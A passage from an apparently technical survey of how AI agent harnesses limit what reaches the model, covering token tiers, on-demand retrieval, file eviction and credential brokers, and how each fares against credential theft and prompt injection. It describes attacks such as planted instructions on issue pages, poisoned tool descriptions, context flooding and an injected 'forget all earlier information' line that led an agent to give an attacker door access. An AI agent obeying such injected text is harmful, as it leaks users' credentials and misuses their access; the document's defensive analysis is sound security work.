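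Privacy settings gave little protection. Many services offer zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts or replies. UA.News reports that a Chinese AI laboratory's systems visited the planted addresses from more than half of the requests Moore sent to its models between July and October. For requests that asked for zero data retention or no data collection, the share was about two-thirds. Cybernews quotes Moore as explaining that a privacy setting binds only the first company to receive a request.

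A visit to a web address is weaker evidence than the use of a stolen key, because nobody tries a key in Amazon's cloud by accident. An automated system might open every link it encounters, perhaps to check for harmful content, without anyone reading the prompt. Even so, a visit means that some system processed the text in a way the customer had not asked for.

After Dragos published its findings, OpenRouter, a popular router, removed three hosting companies from its service. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that OpenRouter also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints until they pass new checks, in some cases only as a precaution. OpenRouter said nobody had broken into its own systems. According to the magazine, neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named the three companies, but ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa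 a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identifies them as Together AI, Phala and Novita.

Phala, Novita and Together AI have each disclosed an incident, according to ENTER.CO's summary of their accounts, whether or not they are the companies OpenRouter removed. An attacker took over a Phala server that was processing requests. Novita misconfigured its routing and sent some requests on to the model's developer for more than five months. At Together AI, an AI coding agent exposed a credential for a code repository, which let an outsider download stored samples of customers' prompts from June and July, including any credentials in them.

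The experiment doesn't show that all AI providers disclose their customers' conversations, as Techno-Science notes. The number of leaks isn't an industry-wide rate either, because it depends on which companies and routes Moore's team chose. Canaries reveal a theft only when someone uses what they stole, so an untriggered canary doesn't prove that a provider is safe. Network Security Magazine says that the intruders almost certainly copied real customers' prompts along with the fake ones, but the canaries can't show how many.

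*Malicious LLM Routers*, from the security vendor Xcitium, summarises a separate audit that comes closer to a rate for routers alone. Of the 28 paid and 400 free routers tested, 17, or about 4%, used Amazon keys that belonged to the researchers. Nine routers also inserted malicious tool calls into the replies they passed back. Developers don't spread their traffic evenly across routers, so 4% is not the chance that a given request reaches a router that steals keys. The inserted tool calls show that a router that receives too much context can also misuse the agent's tools, even without a hostile web page.

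One request from a coding agent can reveal a lot to such a router. Security Arsenal, another security company, describes a decoy service that posed as a free source of AI models and received a request from a real coding session. The request contained the conversation history, file listings, folder paths and a full list of the tools the agent could run on the developer's machine.

Moore's team sent each secret only once, so no rule for dropping old text from later requests would have saved the stolen keys. A harness could have protected them only by removing them before the first request or by never giving them to the model.

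## How does a token budget divided into tiers decide what the model sees?

Some harnesses already leave text out of requests, usually because it takes up too much room. They divide the available tokens into tiers, each with its own limit and rule for what to drop first. This prevents a huge file from pushing out the user's task. But the limits apply to length, so they may not exclude the most dangerous text, which is often short.

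### The assembly algorithm

The harness first works out how many tokens it can fill. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, a study of how agents lose track of their own rules, defines the effective budget as

B = W − F − R

where W is the context window, F is the fixed text that goes into every request, such as tool definitions, and R is the room reserved for the model's answer. Santos-Grueiro counts the system's rules and the latest user request as part of F. A harness can instead give them a tier of their own, as in the example below. A developer can also set B far below what the window allows, and with a window of a million tokens this is the only way for the budget to exclude much.

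Before every request, the harness then follows these steps:

1. Reserve room for the answer, subtract the fixed text, and divide the remaining tokens among the tiers.
2. Place the protected content, which is the system's rules and the user's task. If it doesn't all fit, stop and report an error.
3. Go through the other tiers in order of priority. In each one, add items from the most to the least important until the tier reaches its limit.
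4. Move whatever didn't fit to storage outside the context, and leave a handle that the agent can use to ask for it.
5. Record what went in, what the harness shortened and what it left out.

If the tiers' limits add up to no more than the total budget B, text in one tier can never reduce the room in another. This holds whatever the text contains, because ordinary code counts the tokens and no model has to judge the content. The harness has to do the counting itself. *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping* (2026), which describes one agent coordinating several others, checks the count before every call and never relies on the provider to shorten a request.

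When an agent breaks a rule, the record in step 5 makes it easier for the developer to tell whether the model had received that rule.

### A 50,000-token log

Suppose a developer limits each request and its answer to 12,000 tokens. Tool definitions take up 2,000 and the harness reserves 2,000 for the answer, which leaves a budget of 8,000. The agent then runs the project's tests and gets back a log of 50,000 tokens:

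| Tier | Limit | In use before the log | Sent after the log arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and task | 1,500 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Current work | 3,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Earlier history | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Retrieved text | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Total | 8,000 | 6,100 | 7,100 |

The log belongs to the current-work tier, which has 1,000 tokens free. The harness saves the whole log to disk, sends the model a 1,000-token excerpt that includes a handle to the saved log, and records that it left out the rest. The other three tiers don't change.

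A harness with one global rule, "drop the oldest text first", would have to delete 48,100 of its 56,100 tokens. It would delete the rules and the task first because they arrived first, then the other 4,700 tokens of earlier material and the first 42,000 tokens of the log. The model would receive 8,000 tokens of test output and no indication of what to do with them. If the harness exempts the system prompt, it keeps the rules but still deletes the task if the task arrived as an ordinary user message.

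Dividing the budget into tiers doesn't determine which text fills each tier. If the harness filled the current-work tier with the newest text first, the log would take all 3,000 tokens and push out the file the agent was editing. A limit on each item can prevent this. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes such limits in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. When a file is longer than 30,000 characters, OpenDev gives the model only the first 10,000 and the last 10,000. It also returns at most 50 matches from a search.

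At roughly four characters per token, OpenDev would cut the 50,000-token log to about 5,000 tokens, which is still too much for a 3,000-token tier, so the limit on each item has to be smaller than the tier. Because the cut keeps the beginning and end of a log, an attacker who can write the last line can expect the model to see it.

### What happens to the rules

Santos-Grueiro tested how often different assembly methods lose a trusted rule, such as an instruction not to delete release files until a particular check has succeeded. The test used 25 synthetic sessions based on five kinds of agent. Every method kept the rules in the five sessions that stayed within budget. In the others, the methods lost or damaged a rule this often:

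| Assembly method | Moderate overflow | Severe overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Plain truncation | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Rolling summary of older text | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The agents' own configured methods | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Separate quotas for each source | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Fixing the rules in place | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Separate quotas, which are close to the tiers described above, worked as well as fixing the rules in place. Summarizing did no better than truncation because a summary can weaken a rule while appearing to keep it. For example, "Delete the files only if the check succeeds" might become "clean up the files when appropriate", which permits much more.

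Santos-Grueiro also replayed recorded sessions from two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, with artificially small budgets. A rule stored with the system's protected text survived throughout. When the same rule was in the ordinary history, most of the context managers dropped or weakened it as space ran short, and the rest kept it by exceeding the budget.

These results show what happens when a context overflows, but not how often it does. In their original form, the recorded sessions never filled more than about 11% of the available space. A missing safety rule also doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. In 90 runs with five models, no model proposed an unsafe action, even though the rule was missing or damaged in some runs.

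Protected content can itself grow too large to fit. In an overload test with 48 cases, a harness that fixed the rules in place went ahead with an incomplete set in 25 of them and gave no warning. When Santos-Grueiro added a check that the complete set fitted, the harness stopped in all 25. This is why step 2 includes an error. *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping* has no such error in its main procedure. Its harness is supposed to never shorten the context of the agent it is focusing on and never exceed the total budget, which is impossible if that context alone exceeds the budget.

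### How harnesses choose what to cut

Fixed limits for each tier are only one way to ration tokens. *ContextPipe* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats context assembly like a database query, with separate stages for planning the request, fetching the content, fitting it into the budget, sending it and recording the result. The planner gives each section of the context a token budget and a compression priority. The agent's identity and constraints have a compression priority of "never", so the harness always keeps them.

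How much ContextPipe cuts depends mainly on how full it expects the whole request to be. It calculates a pressure

P = (T + R) / L

where T is the number of input tokens, R is the reserve for the answer and L is the model's limit. It bases R on the lengths of earlier answers, normally using their 75th percentile, because an average would be too small for the occasional very long answer. Below a pressure of 0.60 it cuts nothing. From 0.60 it removes tool definitions that the agent probably won't need, and from 0.75 it also replaces the oldest tool results with placeholders. From 0.90 it drops whole rounds of the conversation, starting with the oldest.

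The system in *RAMPART* (Tomczak, 2026) has no such thresholds and keeps instructions, tool definitions and notes as separate blocks in one ordered list. An optional filter first selects the blocks that resemble the current task. The program then goes down the list, adding blocks until it reaches the token limit, and returns the prompt and the names of the included and excluded blocks. A developer can also do a dry run to see what a limit would exclude.

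The order of the list therefore matters. A developer can mark a block so that other agents can't remove it, but as Tomczak describes it, this doesn't move the block up the list, so the block could still fall beyond the token limit. Position also affects blocks that do get in. Tomczak tested whether Qwen3-8B, a small open model, would follow an invented coding rule placed at different points among 31 blocks. It nearly always did when the rule was among the first seven, but its success rate fell sharply after that.

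Zengram-Lite, a memory system for agents that run in a web browser, is closest to the worked example. It gives each kind of content a share of the budget and fills the share for conversation history from the newest turn backward. Zhang (2026), in *Zengram-Lite*, tested it on a session with five stored facts and twelve turns:

| Budget | Tokens used | Turns kept | Turns skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
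| 200 | 141 | 3 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 579 | 12 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 579 | 12 | 0 |

At the smallest budget, the system left 59 tokens unused even though the nine skipped turns averaged about 49. The limit on history, rather than the total budget, may have kept the next turn out. *MemFlow* (2026), a memory system for small models, avoids this waste by passing unused tokens to lower tiers. It never shortens the top tier, which holds fixed facts and constraints, and it starts any shortening with the bottom tier, which holds raw retrieved text. But if the bottom tier contains web pages, the spare tokens go to text written by strangers, so a developer worried about injection might prefer to leave those tokens unused.

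Zhang's test confirms that the budget works as intended on one small session, but it didn't measure whether the model could still do its job with three turns of history.

### Where the overflow goes

When ContextPipe finds a section of 10,000 tokens or more, such as the 50,000-token log, it can write the content to disk and put a short reference in its place. *Linglong Agent Service* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) describes a system that runs an agent's model calls centrally and its tools on other machines. Its context guard first compresses the conversation, then summarises it more heavily, then moves text to files, checking the size after each step. If the request is still too large, the guard returns an error instead of sending it.

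That refusal is safer than quietly dropping the task. However, the guard switches off if the size of the model's context window isn't set. Zhang and Jiang haven't measured how much information the compression loses or how long it takes.

The four systems differ in what they give up and what they tell the developer:

| System | What it gives up first | Where the rest remains | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
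| ContextPipe | Unneeded tool definitions, then old tool results | On disk, for large sections | Every cut it made or skipped, with the reason |
| RAMPART | Blocks at the end of the list | In its list of blocks | The names of excluded blocks |
| Linglong | Detail, through summaries | In files | An error if the request still doesn't fit |
| Zengram-Lite | The oldest turns | In its database | The number of turns kept, summarised and skipped |

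Moving text out of the context can create new leaks. If the log contains a password, the file on disk now contains it too, and an agent that reloads the file brings the password back into the context. If the harness asks a model to summarise the text instead, that model has to read the original, so the provider may receive a password that never appears in the agent's next request. An injection in the original could also influence the summary.

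Of the four, only ContextPipe has a published comparison on real coding tasks. Xu and colleagues ran just 3 of the 79 tasks in a benchmark subset, three times each. ContextPipe sent an average of about 731,000 tokens per run, compared with 1,045,000 for a harness that appended everything. But changing the context broke the cache and more than doubled the number of uncached tokens, so ContextPipe saved money only where cached tokens cost more than 14.5% as much as new ones. In one published trace, it began cutting when the request was only about 20% full, so the test seems to have used lower thresholds than those above. Xu and colleagues measured cost and speed but did not test for leaks or injection.

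### Flooding as an attack

An attacker can also fill a context deliberately. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to do it: return an enormous tool output, add useless text that the harness keeps resending, or return errors that make the agent keep retrying. The attack succeeds if the user pays for far more tokens than the task required, even if the agent finishes the task.

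Tiers compare well with the first two methods. Suppose a 50,000-token log first appears in request 11 of the 40-request session. Under the append rule, the log alone adds 1.5 million tokens by the end. With a budget of 8,000 tokens per request, the tiers hold at most 320,000 tokens across all 40 requests.

Tiers don't limit the number of requests, so an agent stuck in a loop can still run up a large bill. Chen and colleagues therefore give each subtask a single token allowance, which the agent can't renew by retrying or changing its plan. Interrupted subtasks can draw on a shared but limited recovery pool.

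Tool definitions need their own limit because they sit outside the tiers, where an attacker can still use them to flood the context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attacker who registers many extra tool definitions, none of which contains a malicious instruction. In the example above, 4,000 more tokens of definitions would reduce the budget from 8,000 to 4,000, or push the total over the developer's limit if the harness didn't adjust.

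The extra text can also weaken rules that are still in the context. The same paper reports that models follow prohibitions less reliably as the context grows, while instructions to do something are less affected. Its experiments used stand-in rules with the same structure as security rules, and whether real ones weaken at the same rate remains untested. If they do, putting a rule in a protected tier guarantees only that the model receives it, not that the model follows it. A small total budget gives some further protection by limiting the amount of text around the rule.

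### Why a short secret still gets through

A token budget limits how much text the model sees, regardless of what the text contains. An API key may take only a few dozen tokens, and a settings file with four credentials might take 200. A one-line injection can be even shorter. In the worked example, the current-work tier had 1,000 tokens free before the log arrived, enough for both the settings file and the injection. Cutting the log to 1,000 tokens removes 98% of it, but any password in the remaining excerpt still reaches the provider in full.

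Tiers can still reduce how long a credential stays in the context. In the 40-request session, if every tool output is 1,000 tokens long and the current-work tier keeps the latest three outputs, the settings file appears only in requests 4 to 6 and the issue page only in requests 11 to 13. The credentials and the injection are then never in the context together, whereas under the append rule they were together for 30 requests.

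This protection is accidental, though. If every output were 100 tokens long, the same tier would hold the latest 30 outputs. The settings file would stay until request 33, and the credentials and injection would appear together in 23 requests. The harness might also copy the credentials or the injection into the earlier-history tier. In both cases, the provider receives all four credentials in request 4.

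Filtering by relevance doesn't solve the problem either. Tomczak warns that the usual similarity scores can't distinguish an instruction to always do something from one to never do it, because both use nearly the same words. An injection that describes the agent's task could therefore score well.

### Adding sensitivity and trust

A harness could give each piece of text two more labels, one for how sensitive it is and one for how far to trust its source. To protect a secret, a label has to be able to exclude text even when there is room for it. Using the labels only to rank text would not be enough, because ranking matters only when space is short. In the worked example, 900 tokens were still free after the log arrived. If 200 of those were in the settings file's tier, the file would be included even if it ranked last.

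The harness would therefore apply the labels as rules before it fills the tiers. One rule might allow a credential in a request only when the current step needs the model to see it. In the 40-request session, this would reduce the credentials in request 4 from four to at most one. Another rule might forbid credentials and untrusted text in the same request, which would make it harder for an attacker to extract credentials through the instructions on the issue page. Neither rule would prevent the agent from following those instructions and misusing its other tools. The harness could also use a trust label to put strangers' text in its own small tier, where it couldn't crowd out documents from better sources.

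The labels have to be right, and they have to stay with the text when the harness or the model copies it. A password in a printed error message arrives with no label, so something has to recognise it. A summary of an untrusted web page should be as untrusted as the page. The roles that models already use are a poor substitute for these labels, because a ranking based on roles would promote a sentence from a web page once the agent had saved it to a memory file, as in the attacks by Li and colleagues.

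As their developers describe them, none of the four systems ranks text by sensitivity or by trust in its source. ContextPipe's catalogue records nine properties of each source, including its expected size, its priority and whether the harness could fetch it again, but not its sensitivity or trustworthiness. RAMPART records who wrote each block and uses this to decide who may remove it, but this doesn't affect the block's place in the list. Zengram-Lite can trace a fact to the conversation turn it came from and gives it a confidence score, which rises when the agent confirms the fact but doesn't measure whether the source is hostile. Linglong's guard responds to size. In describing a debugging tool that comes with Linglong, Zhang and Jiang warn that shortening values and blocking certain names do not adequately remove secrets.

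The survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) finds the same separation across the field. Research on token budgets treats all tokens alike, while security research tests defences without a token budget.

Santos-Grueiro's reference design, ControlCapsule, comes closest to combining them. It labels text by origin and reserves a separate budget for trusted rules, so strangers' text can't displace them, however long it is. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that the full design works better than adding the current rules to every request and checking that they fit. The separate budget protects only the rules. A credential in an ordinary tool output would go into the data budget, along with any text from strangers.

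## What does fetching information only when it is needed keep out?

A credential is usually short enough to fit into any tier, so a length limit alone won't keep it out. Retrieval on demand leaves out any text the model hasn't requested. The context contains only a handle, such as a file's path or a tool's name and one-line description, and the harness loads the full text when the model requests it. If the model never requests a file, the provider never receives its contents.

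Coding agents already fetch files partly on demand. An agent sees a list of file names and opens the ones it selects, rather than starting with the whole project in its context. However, it often opens a whole file to find a few lines, and the harness then keeps the whole file in the context. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, measured how much tool output agents later used. They counted a line as used if the agent later referred to a value in it, such as a number or a file path. In their benchmark runs, agents used 27% of the tokens in tool outputs and 29% of those in file reads. They used nothing from 36% of the outputs.

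An agent can learn something from a line, such as that a test passed, without repeating any of it, so the true shares are probably higher. Still, the harness could have left out much of the text if it had known in advance which parts mattered. If it leaves out a part that matters, fetching that part takes an extra call.

### Tools and skills

Tool definitions are easier to leave out than files, because a name and a short description are often enough to tell whether a tool is relevant. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, describes several ways of doing this. Claude Code has 43 tools and loads only a core group at first. The model finds the rest with a search tool, by keyword or by name. Codex does the same by default for tools connected through MCP. Hermes uses search only when definitions from MCP and plugins would take up more than 10% of the context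 window. OpenCode similarly leaves out the full text of skills until it is needed.

Fetching tool descriptions only when they are needed limits the reach of malicious ones like those Jia and colleagues tested. A malicious description no longer goes out with every request, but appears only if a search returns it. The catalogue remains exposed, because an attacker can still put an injection in the short description that serves as a tool's handle.

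Loading tool definitions partway through a session can also break the prompt cache, since the tool list normally comes near the start of a request. *CacheRouter* (2026) avoids this by keeping the main model's list fixed and reaching all other tools through a separate channel.

Hiding a tool from the model doesn't block it if the harness will run any call with a valid name, because an injection can supply that name. *Parallax* (2026) describes an agent that avoids this problem because it can't call a tool it hasn't loaded. Each model call starts with one tool, which only loads groups of other tools. A task that only analyses text may load no groups, so an injection has no other tools to misuse. But the loading request skips the system's security check, because loading a definition has no side effects. If an injection persuades the model to load the email tools, the system must then block any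 harmful call the model makes with them.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) describes Skilder, a system that puts a firmer limit on what the model can load. Skilder shows the agent four general tools and a list of roles, such as first-line support. When the agent picks a role, Skilder sends that role's instructions and unlocks its tools. It refuses calls to any others. The list contains only the roles permitted for that session, and the agent can't add to it.

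In one test by Stettler and colleagues, a user in an ordinary support conversation claimed to have a manager's approval and told the agent to delete some accounts. They ran the test ten times with each of six models. Agents that could see all the tools behaved safely in 58% of the runs, compared with 100% under Skilder. But a team of specialist agents also reached 100% when only certain specialists were available. This suggests that the protection came from the fixed restriction rather than from gradual loading.

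Stettler and colleagues work for the company that makes Skilder and tested a simulation of its access controls rather than the live product. Loading by request was also too difficult for some models. Qwen 3.5 122B and Ministral 3 14B often failed to reach the tools they needed because they did not complete the steps for choosing a role.

### How Pichay evicts and reloads files

Mason's proxy, which replaces old file contents with one-line notes, is called Pichay. It borrows from virtual memory, the technique by which an operating system moves data out of a computer's fast memory and brings it back when a program asks for it. Pichay does the same with files in the context:

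1. The harness sends its complete request to Pichay, which looks for tool outputs that are more than four user turns old and larger than 500 bytes.
2. Pichay replaces each of these with a handle and forwards the shortened request to the provider. For a file, the handle gives the path and size and tells the model to read the file again if it needs the contents.
3. If the model later makes the same tool call with the same arguments, Pichay records a page fault, meaning that the model has asked for something Pichay evicted.
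4. The file returns to the context. When it next becomes old enough to evict, Pichay checks whether its contents match the evicted version. If they do, Pichay pins the file, which keeps it in the context for the rest of the session.
5. If the agent edits the file and reads it again, Pichay removes the pin, and the new version can be evicted in its turn.

Pichay never evicts error messages, because the model may need them for debugging. It does evict other command output and search results, although the model usually can't get these back.

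A handle always points to the current version of a file. If the password in a settings file has changed since Pichay evicted that file, the model gets the new password by rereading it.

Pichay also lets the model take part in these decisions through two added tools, one for releasing files early and one for restoring evicted text. It intercepts calls to these tools before they reach the harness. Page faults were very rare when Mason replayed recorded sessions, but one long live session produced them almost constantly.

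### What the eviction rule misses

Pichay's rule saves tokens, but a rule for protecting credentials would be quite different. A command that prints one API key might return 100 bytes, far below the 500-byte threshold, so the key stays in the context until the session ends. A password inside an error message also stays, however long the message is. The settings file in the 40-request session might be around 800 bytes, just large enough to evict.

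Pichay also measures age in user turns rather than requests. If a turn means a new message from the person using the agent, all 40 requests could take place within one turn, and nothing would become old enough to remove. Mason also describes a graduated version of the rule, in which the model is prompted to tidy up when the context reaches 60,000 tokens and automatic eviction starts only at 100,000.

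Pinning can make the exposure worse. If the agent reads the settings file, loses it to eviction and then rereads it when the file hasn't changed, Pichay will keep all four credentials in the context from then on. An attacker could cause this by planting an instruction to check the settings again. The tool for restoring evicted text also bypasses the harness, because Pichay answers the call from its own stored copy. A harness that requires the user's approval to open a settings file therefore couldn't request it before the text was restored.

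As with any eviction, the provider has already received the settings file by the time Pichay replaces it with a handle. The harness keeps the complete history, which Pichay relies on as a backup, so the credentials also remain on the user's machine.

### The 40-request session under a four-request rule

Suppose the harness had a simpler rule that dropped every tool output after four requests, whatever its size. The settings file would then appear in requests 4 to 7 and the issue page in requests 11 to 14. The provider would still receive all four credentials, but they would never be in the context together with the attacker's instructions.

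This depends on how far apart the agent opened the two. If the harness keeps each output for L requests, and two outputs first appear in requests i and j, the number of requests that contain both is

max(0, L − |i − j|)

The settings file and the issue page are seven requests apart, so they never appear in the same request if L is seven or less. With L = 10, they appear together in three requests. If the agent had opened the issue page right after the settings file, they would appear together in three requests even under the four-request rule.

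The calculation also assumes that the agent doesn't open the settings file again. If the harness leaves a handle in its place, request 11 contains both the attacker's instructions to collect keys and a note of where to find them. The model needs no special training to act on such a note. Mason reports that when a fresh copy of a model resumed a session containing Pichay's handles, it reread the files without being told to. If the model's reply to request 11 rereads the settings file, the credentials return in request 12 and share three requests with the issue page. The eviction then adds only one tool call to the attack.

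### One field instead of a file

A harness can also reduce what enters the context by fetching only the part the agent needs. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, give the example of an agent that needs an email address and calls a contact lookup tool. The tool also returns the phone number, street address, description and comments, and an attacker may have written the comments.

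Before each tool call, ParseData prompts a model to specify what data it expects, in what format and within what limits, such as an age between 0 and 120. When the result arrives, a model extracts only the data that meets this description, and the agent never sees the rest. If the expected data is an email address, an instruction to transfer money normally stays out because it doesn't fit the format.

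ParseData doesn't work when the agent needs a long piece of free text, such as an email it has to summarise. Yu and colleagues therefore added a second module, CheckTool, which shows the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the system rejects the text or removes the part that caused the call. With both modules, attacks on three open models in AgentDojo succeeded less than 1% of the time on average. The agents completed a moderate share of their tasks under attack. The attacks used three standard wordings, none written to defeat ParseData.

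The model that extracts the data still reads the whole result, so if a commercial provider runs that model, the provider receives everything in the result, including any credentials, even though the agent's context contains only one field. Extracting a value from a settings file doesn't require a model, because an ordinary program can find the line with a given name and return only that line. In the 40-request session, this would leave out the three unneeded credentials.

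A filter can also limit what the agent sends to a tool. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes one in which a second model sees the user's task, the tool's description and the arguments the agent wrote, and passes on only the arguments the tool needs. This could stop a malicious tool from collecting conversation history, as in the attacks by Jia and colleagues. But the attacker may have written the tool's description to make the history seem necessary. *ToolMinimize* (2026) likewise removes unneeded personal data from tool calls. Its 90 test scenarios used programmed imitations of four models, so they don't show how well it would handle a real agent's calls.

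### AgentSandbox's data minimizer

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, filter everything an agent knows about its user. In their framework, AgentSandbox, a persistent agent holds the user's profile and has no direct contact with outside services. For each task, the system creates an ephemeral agent that does the work and then disappears. A model called the data minimizer sits between the two agents, with instructions to release only what the task needs. If a release seems too risky for what it would achieve, the system can ask the user to justify it.

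Suppose a user asks for a five-day trip to Paris, and a compromised hotel service tries to get the user's social security number. However persuasive the request, the ephemeral agent can't reveal the number because the agent never received it. If the booking required a card number, the agent would have that number, and the hotel service could try to misuse it.

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSandbox in AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They compared it with several other defences, including a tool filter, which selects the tools a task needs before the agent starts. Averaged over the four kinds of task, the results were:

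| Defence | Benign utility | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 58.8% | 44.4% |
| Tool filter | 71.2% | 60.1% | 8.9% |
| AgentSandbox | 82.0% | 65.0% | 4.3% |

(The text of the paper gives 58.84% as the undefended attack success rate, but that is the average for tasks completed under attack.)

AgentSandbox stopped more attacks than the tool filter and lost much less benign utility. However, the test can't show how much of this came from withholding data, because AgentSandbox also filters outside messages, checks the agent's replies and sets rules for which tools the agent may use, and Zhang and colleagues tested all of these together. Even the data minimizer's own instructions deal mostly with allowing and restricting tools, and choosing data from the user's profile is just one item among them.

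In one of their recorded runs, the user asked for the month's total spending, and a note in a bank record told the agent to send money to an attacker. The note entered the agent's context and the agent tried to make the payment, but a rule against using the payment tool stopped it.

### SEAgent's memory

AgentSandbox discards a whole agent after each task, whereas SEAgent keeps the agent and clears its context. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a round as everything from a user's message until the agent has no more tool calls to make. During a round, SEAgent builds a graph of how information has passed between tools, documents and agents, and checks each new tool call against rules about these paths. One rule blocks any call that would change something important once the agent has read unverified outside content.

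SEAgent clears both the context and the graph at the end of each round. If it cleared only the graph, an instruction from a web page, such as one to grant access to the user's location at the next request, would stay in the context. The agent could then obey it in a later round, when the graph would no longer show where it came from.

The agent may still need something from an earlier round, so SEAgent stores every user message and tool response, labeled with its origin, in a record that it never alters. When the user sends a new message, a separate model picks the relevant entries but can't rewrite them. SEAgent copies these entries word for word into the new context and adds their origins to the new graph, so text from a web page is still labeled as such and subject to the same rules. Compaction doesn't guarantee this, because a summary can make an attacker's sentence look like the agent's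 own conclusion.

In AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an undefended agent and never against SEAgent. They failed because of SEAgent's rules on tool calls, not its memory. In a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the rules blocked calls about as often as attacks had succeeded without a defence, so the model was still following the injected instructions and the rules were blocking the resulting calls. Each AgentDojo test is also a single user request, so clearing the context afterward can't affect the outcome.

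Ji and colleagues separately measured how the memory affected ordinary work. With the memory on, the agent made 68.3% of its tool calls correctly in a benchmark of short dialogues, compared with 73.0% for an agent that kept everything. In longer simulated conversations about travel and mortgages, it met the users' goals slightly more often and used about a third fewer tokens, though users had to send more messages.

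A coding agent that works alone benefits little from this design. The 40-request session is a single round, so SEAgent would clear nothing until the end, and the credentials and the issue page would still be together for 30 requests. The rule about outside content could stop the theft, but it could also stop the agent from doing its job, because an agent that fixes a bug from a public issue page has to change code after reading what a stranger wrote.

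### Who decides what to fetch?

All these systems need something to judge what is relevant, and if a model does it, an attacker can try to influence its judgment. The simplest way is to tell the agent to open the settings file, but an attacker can also manipulate the search. *ToolFlood* (2026) describes an attack that fills the top search results with the attacker's tools, so that the legitimate ones never reach the model. *CacheRouter* notes that designers of tool search have mainly tried to improve its selection of tools. Better selection is weak evidence of how the search performs when someone is trying to mislead it.

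One defense is to set the limits before the agent reads anything untrusted, as Skilder does with its list of roles. An injection can still persuade the model to ask for an administrator's tools, but Skilder will refuse. AgentSandbox also makes its first selection from the user's request and profile, before the ephemeral agent contacts anyone. Setting limits early works best when a task's needs are predictable. A coding agent often discovers halfway through that it needs another file, and by then it may have read a hostile web page. Asking the user for approval is safer at that point, but a user who gets too many requests may approve them without reading them.

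Another reply is to have ordinary code choose what to keep in context. In *ClawVM* (Rafique and Bindschaedler, 2026), the harness does this under a token budget and guarantees a minimum level of detail for each type of content. An injection can't change a fixed rule, but this rule has the same weakness as the tiers, since it doesn't depend on whether content is secret. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) takes the opposite approach with VISTA, which shows the model a dashboard of what is in its context, what is in the archive and how much room is left. This helps the model manage a long task, but everything in the archive remains recoverable in full, so an attacker who can steer the model can make it retrieve anything stored there.

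A harness can also let the model fetch anything and restrict what the agent can do with the data. *Parallax* labels data by sensitivity when the agent reads it, based on the file's path and patterns in its contents. Anything the agent derives from a restricted file inherits the label, and the system blocks the agent from sending it to a network address. If the labels are right, an injection that makes the agent open the settings file can't make it send the credentials to such an address. The provider still receives them when the harness sends the file's contents to the model.

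### When the fetched text is hostile

If an agent needs the issue page to do its job, fetching only what it needs will still bring in that page, along with whatever strangers have written there. The same is true of tool descriptions. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) shows that an attacker can poison the description of a harmless tool so that the model misuses a more dangerous one. Loading fewer tools makes the model less likely to see both descriptions together, but one search can return both.

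The paper's defence, Tool-Guard, checks a suspicious call before running it. It separates the tools into groups and has the model plan again in isolation so that the poisoned description can't affect the sensitive tool. Tool-Guard cut successful attacks to a negligible level in two benchmarks but used about 1.5 times as many tokens.

An injection that can't change which tools an agent calls may still change what the agent puts into a call. Ji and colleagues attacked a smart-home agent whose sequence of tool calls was already fixed. The owner asked it to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added a line to the message, telling the agent to forget all earlier information and giving a different ID. The agent gave the attacker access. Fetching only the ID might not have prevented this, because a false ID can have the same format as the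 real one.

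## Can an agent use a credential that the model never sees?

Extracting one line from a settings file keeps three of its four credentials out of the context, but the model still receives the fourth, which it rarely needs. To upload a package, for example, the model has to choose the package and the server, but it doesn't need the password, which only the server has to check. A trusted program outside the model, called a credential broker, can hold the password and add it to the outgoing request. This blocks most of the ways an agent can leak credentials. It does much less to stop an attacker from misusing the agent's access, and it can't hide data that the model has to read.

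### One authenticated call

Suppose the agent in the 40-request session has to upload a package, and the user has moved the server's password out of the settings file and into a broker. The upload then takes five steps:

1. The model writes a tool call that names a connector, such as "package-server", and the file to upload. A connector is a stored record of a service's address and how to log in to it. The model sees the connector's name but not the credential.
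2. The harness runs the call in a sandbox that contains no credentials, so the request leaves the sandbox without a password.
3. The broker intercepts the request and compares its destination with the address in the record. If they match, the broker takes the password from a separate store and attaches it.
4. The server checks the password, accepts the package and sends a reply.
5. The broker removes the password from the reply if the server has repeated it, and the harness appends the reply to the context.

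Kenney and colleagues describe a version of this in Corvic Security Vault, their employer's product. Anthropic uses a similar design for Claude agents that work in Slack, a workplace messaging service. If a request matches a credential rule, Anthropic's proxy attaches the credential. The proxy sends other requests without a credential if their destination is on a list of permitted sites, and blocks the rest. An administrator can also limit a credential to one part of a site, or to requests that only read data.

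*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that also removes secrets from replies, as in step 5. Removing a known password is easy, but a login service may reply with a new access token that the broker has never stored. The broker then has to recognise the token by its format or its position in the reply.

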